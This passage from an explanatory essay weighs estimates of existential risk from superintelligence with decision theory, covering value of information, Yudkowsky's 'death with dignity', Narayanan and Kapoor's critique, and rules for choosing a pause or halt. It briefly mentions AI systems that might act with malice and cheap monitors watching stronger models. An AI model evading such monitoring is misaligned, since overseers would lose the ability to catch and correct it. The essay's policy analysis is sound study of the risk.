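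If the person who is 99.9 percent sure is right about the odds, the measure raises the chance of survival by 4.9 percentage points. If the chance was really 90 percent, the measure lowers it by 85 points. She should therefore reject the measure if she thinks the 90 percent figure has more than about a 5.5 percent chance of being correct. In the 1977 experiments, people who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 were wrong 12 to 19 percent of the time. If she is wrong that often, humanity has at least a 12 percent chance of surviving without the measure, compared with 5 percent with it.

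Soares told Greenberg that if a country tried to build superintelligence and diplomacy failed, other countries should use special forces to sabotage the project. He compared this to the American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, and said that superintelligence is more lethal than a nuclear exchange. But sabotaging a nuclear-armed country's project could start a nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10 percent could reasonably support a treaty against building it but oppose enforcing the treaty with such sabotage.

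Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as Soares, but he warns that desperate schemes usually do harm. He objects to people who justify a plan's assumptions by saying that everyone will die anyway if they're false. In his experience, people who do this don't stop at one assumption. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.1 percent chance of being real. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something turned out easier than expected and people were in a position to take advantage of it, which a reckless scheme could prevent.

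### What more evidence is worth

New evidence helps with a decision only if it could change it. Suppose a study could reveal for certain whether superintelligence would be catastrophic before people choose between building it and halting, and that halting would lose 5 percent of what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a person assigns to catastrophe. If she would otherwise halt, the study helps her only if superintelligence turns out to be safe, because she can then build it and keep the 5 percent. The study is therefore worth (1 − p) × 5 percent of what is at stake to her. If she would otherwise build, the study helps her only if superintelligence turns out to be catastrophic, because she can then halt and lose 5 percent instead of everything. In that case, the study is worth p × 95 percent.

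| Chance of catastrophe | Best choice without the study | Value of the study, as a share of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Build | 0.0095% |
| 0.1% | Build | 0.095% |
| 1% | Build | 0.95% |
| 5% | Either | 4.75% |
| 10% | Halt | 4.5% |
| 50% | Halt | 2.5% |
| 99.9% | Halt | 0.005% |

Someone who is 10 percent confident and someone who is 99.9 percent confident would both choose the halt without the study, but the study is worth 900 times as much to the first person.

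Real studies are rarely conclusive, which widens the gap. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would drop the halt after seeing evidence about twice as likely if superintelligence is safe as if it is dangerous. Someone at 99.9 percent would need evidence about 19,000 times as likely. Someone at 0.1 percent would start to support the halt after seeing evidence about 53 times as likely if superintelligence is dangerous as if it is safe.

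Overconfident people therefore also underestimate how much they could learn. Someone who is 99.9 percent confident values the study at 0.005 percent of what is at stake. If people like her are right only 84 percent of the time, the study is worth 0.8 percent, or 160 times as much.

Modest improvements also seem less useful to people with extreme estimates of the risk. Suppose better security at AI companies would double the odds of survival. If the risk is 10 percent, the chance of survival rises from 90 to about 94.7 percent, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. If the risk is 99.9 percent, the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, a gain of only 0.1 points. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the gain is only 0.05 points.

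Kraus favors several such measures, including tighter security at AI companies and biology labs and using cheap AI systems to watch stronger ones for signs of malice. Soares told Greenberg that he doesn't think more transparency from AI companies would help. He also thinks that a single international project, even a slow and careful one, would kill everyone, because people couldn't learn from a fatal mistake. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a car speeding toward a cliff, where faulty seatbelts are not the main problem. Putting the seatbelts second makes sense if the cliff is certain. A driver who sees a 10 percent chance of a cliff should still try to stop, but she should also fix the seatbelts in case she can't.

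### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's survival was unattainable and that people should try to help it "die with dignity". Despite the date, he meant the argument seriously. He proposed measuring dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so that a project earns one point, or bit, each time it doubles the odds. If s is the chance of survival, the number of bits is

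log₂(s / (1 − s))

The table shows what one more bit does at different starting points.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 |

Every row is worth the same amount of dignity, but the improvement from 50 percent saves about 167 times as many lives on average as the one from 0.1 percent.

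The best argument for counting in bits is that small gains can build on one another. If ten projects each double the odds of survival, they raise its probability from 0.1 percent to about 51 percent. The first project adds only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds nearly 17, but the tenth adds that much only because of the nine before it. Someone who looked only at percentage points might never start the first project. However, the first project achieves very little if nobody carries out the other nine.

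Counting in bits can also mislead someone who isn't sure how bad the situation is. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. A project that doubles the odds of survival in both cases raises her overall estimate by about 1.8 points, and about 95 percent of that gain comes from the hopeful case. She should therefore favor projects that would work well in that case. She avoids the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky warns about, because she still gives the hopeful case only a 10 percent chance. Consistent with this reasoning, Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought survival was about 50 percent likely, and was now trying somewhat less hard.

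In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish is willing to assume that people should maximize the log odds, but he finds talk of dying with dignity depressing and demotivating. He suggests playing to your outs instead, a term from card games, where an out is a card that could still win a losing hand.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on any of these numbers. They think a forecaster could try to justify such a number in three ways, and that none of them works for AI.

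A forecaster could support an estimate of existential risk from AI by looking at similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. She could also use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how their frequency falls with size, but no such theory exists for technology and governance. Or she could ask people to trust her judgment because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record of predicting elections wouldn't make someone believable if they announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

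They add that scoring can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If they forecast different events, showing that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. If they forecast the same events, most of the random variation cancels, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the log score, but that is still far more than one person could make.

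Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the risk estimate behind the policy. Because of this burden of proof, they discuss reasons forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the tendency of worried people to join the field, but not reasons forecasters might underestimate it. That may be a fair way to decide who has to make the case for a law, but it can't show how large the risk is. People who build superintelligence also impose a risk on others who haven't agreed to it, and Soares thinks the burden of proof should fall on the builders.

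Policymakers may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times too high for the label. At 15 percent, she should support a halt that gives up 5 percent of what is at stake.

The economist Tim Harford points out that people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention, and that focusing on AI can distract them from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He also argues that even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. A maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider that people might want that power in laptops and game consoles, so even a correct forecast could have left the company making the wrong machines.

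A government can't tell from a p(doom) of 10 percent whether the danger would come from a company's mistake, a stolen model or a race between countries, and each calls for a different response. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for more than one number, but a weaker reason for them to give none, because the government also needs some idea of how much the response is worth.

The main problem with refusing to use a probability is that the government still has to choose. If it rejects a halt that would work and would sacrifice 5 percent of what is at stake, it is acting as if the risk were below 5 percent, unless it has some other objection. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI would probably increase it. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*,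 Scott Alexander, who put the risk at 33 percent, criticizes the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. He says the argument would be bad even if AI did turn out fine.

Another commenter argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless because there is no baseline for the risk without safety work. People can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them, then work out how much deflection helps. But companies make AI systems more controllable as a normal part of building a useful product. The commenter's conclusion is too strong, because a government deciding whether to act only needs to compare the chance of catastrophe if it acts with the chance if it doesn't.

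### Choosing without a reliable probability

Governments already face a decision like this. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that by November most discussions of AI safety in San Francisco were about whether to slow down or pause AI before it could rapidly improve itself, though he doubts this is the right discussion to have.

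Suppose a government can let companies continue at full speed, make them slow down, or halt development. A safe outcome without any delay is worth 100 points and a catastrophe is worth zero. Slowing down subtracts 1 point and halves the risk, while a halt subtracts 5 points and removes it. These numbers are only illustrations. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Full speed | Slow down | Halt |
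|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 98.95 | 95 |
| 5% | 95 | 96.5 | 95 |
| 10% | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 49.05 | 95 |

Someone who trusts a single probability picks the option with the highest number in the row. Full speed is best when that probability is below 2 percent, slowing down between 2 and 8 percent, and a halt above 8 percent.

Now suppose the government believes only that the risk is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. One cautious approach is to reject a choice only if another does better at every probability in the range. Here that rules out none of the three choices, since each is best somewhere in the range. It can rule some out if the range is narrower or in a different place. For example, if everyone's estimate is between 10 and 99.9 percent, a halt is always best.

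Another approach is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value in the range. The worst case is 90 for full speed, 94 for slowing down and 95 for a halt, so under this rule the government should halt. Critics object that the rule ignores every estimate except the most pessimistic one.

A government that wants to do tolerably well across the whole range can instead minimize its greatest possible regret, the gap between its choice and the best choice at the same probability. Full speed falls short by at most 5 points, when the risk is 10 percent, and a halt by at most 4.9, when the risk is 0.1 percent. Slowing down never falls short by more than 1 point, so a government following this rule would choose it.

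That answer depends on whose estimates the government includes. If any of them is above about 18 percent, the regret rule switches to a halt, so including Bengio's 20 percent would have the same effect as including Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent. The government could fairly leave out Yampolskiy's estimate because his confidence is too extreme, but it would need a different reason to leave out Bengio's.

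A precautionary rule gives special weight to irreversible harm. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage to the environment was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Applied to AI, this rule favors at least slowing development, and perhaps halting it. But because the rule covers only cost-effective measures, someone still has to weigh the downsides of delay. Some of these may also be irreversible, because people may die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. Unlike extinction, though, a halt can be reversed if a government comes to regret it.

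A reversible precaution is especially useful if people will learn something while it is in place. Suppose a temporary pause takes away half a point, and researchers are certain to find out during it whether superintelligence would be safe. If the risk is 1 percent, pausing and then deciding is worth 99.45 points, compared with 99 for full speed. If the risk is 0.1 percent, pausing is worth 99.5 points, which is less than the 99.9 for full speed. If the risk is 99.9 percent, pausing is worth 94.5 points, slightly less than the 95 for halting for good. So people who are nearly certain, in either direction, have the least use for a temporary pause.

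Narayanan and Kapoor propose their own test: a policy should suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Slowing down would fail this test in the example above because it loses a point when there is no danger. It could pass if the extra time had other benefits, such as better protection against hackers. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways accepted this test but also wanted policies to help if the risk is high. Better security might meet both conditions, but someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent would consider it far from enough.

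### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Maximizing expected value can also lead to absurd choices when the stakes are vast. Suppose the future could hold 10 quadrillion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average, so it would seem better than a project certain to save 9,000. If someone gives extinction an infinite negative value, even the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minuscule chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything they would give up in life.

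Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument isn't a Pascal's wager. Soares told Greenberg that people often mishear him as saying the risk is tiny but still worth attention, when he actually expects disaster. Most of the estimates in the debate aren't tiny either. Someone who supports a halt because she sees a 10 percent risk to people alive today doesn't need to count future generations. Even a 1 percent risk of losing billions of lives, which Narayanan and Kapoor worry would justify drastic policies, is too large to be a Pascal's wager, since people regularly insure their homes against much smaller risks.

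The objection is stronger against someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion and still wants to make it humanity's top priority. One possible answer is that such small probabilities shouldn't count at all. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within a day. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 percent is the same number. But a fixed cutoff lets people ignore a large danger by dividing it into small ones. A hundred independent risks of 1 in 20,000 are each below Buffon's limit, and together they come to about 0.5 percent.

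Another response is that the far-fetched risks of doing something and of not doing it often cancel out, as Ord and colleagues argued about dropping a pencil. Halting AI might also have a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction, for example by leaving people without the technology to stop an asteroid. But people who worry about superintelligence think they have more reason to expect a disaster from building it than from halting.

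Some philosophers put a limit on how much any outcome can matter, so that a tiny enough chance of a huge gain can never outweigh a guaranteed benefit. But once an outcome is near the limit, saving billions more people adds almost nothing to its value. Other philosophers accept that even a tiny chance of a vast enough gain can be worth more than a guaranteed benefit, because they find the alternatives even harder to believe.
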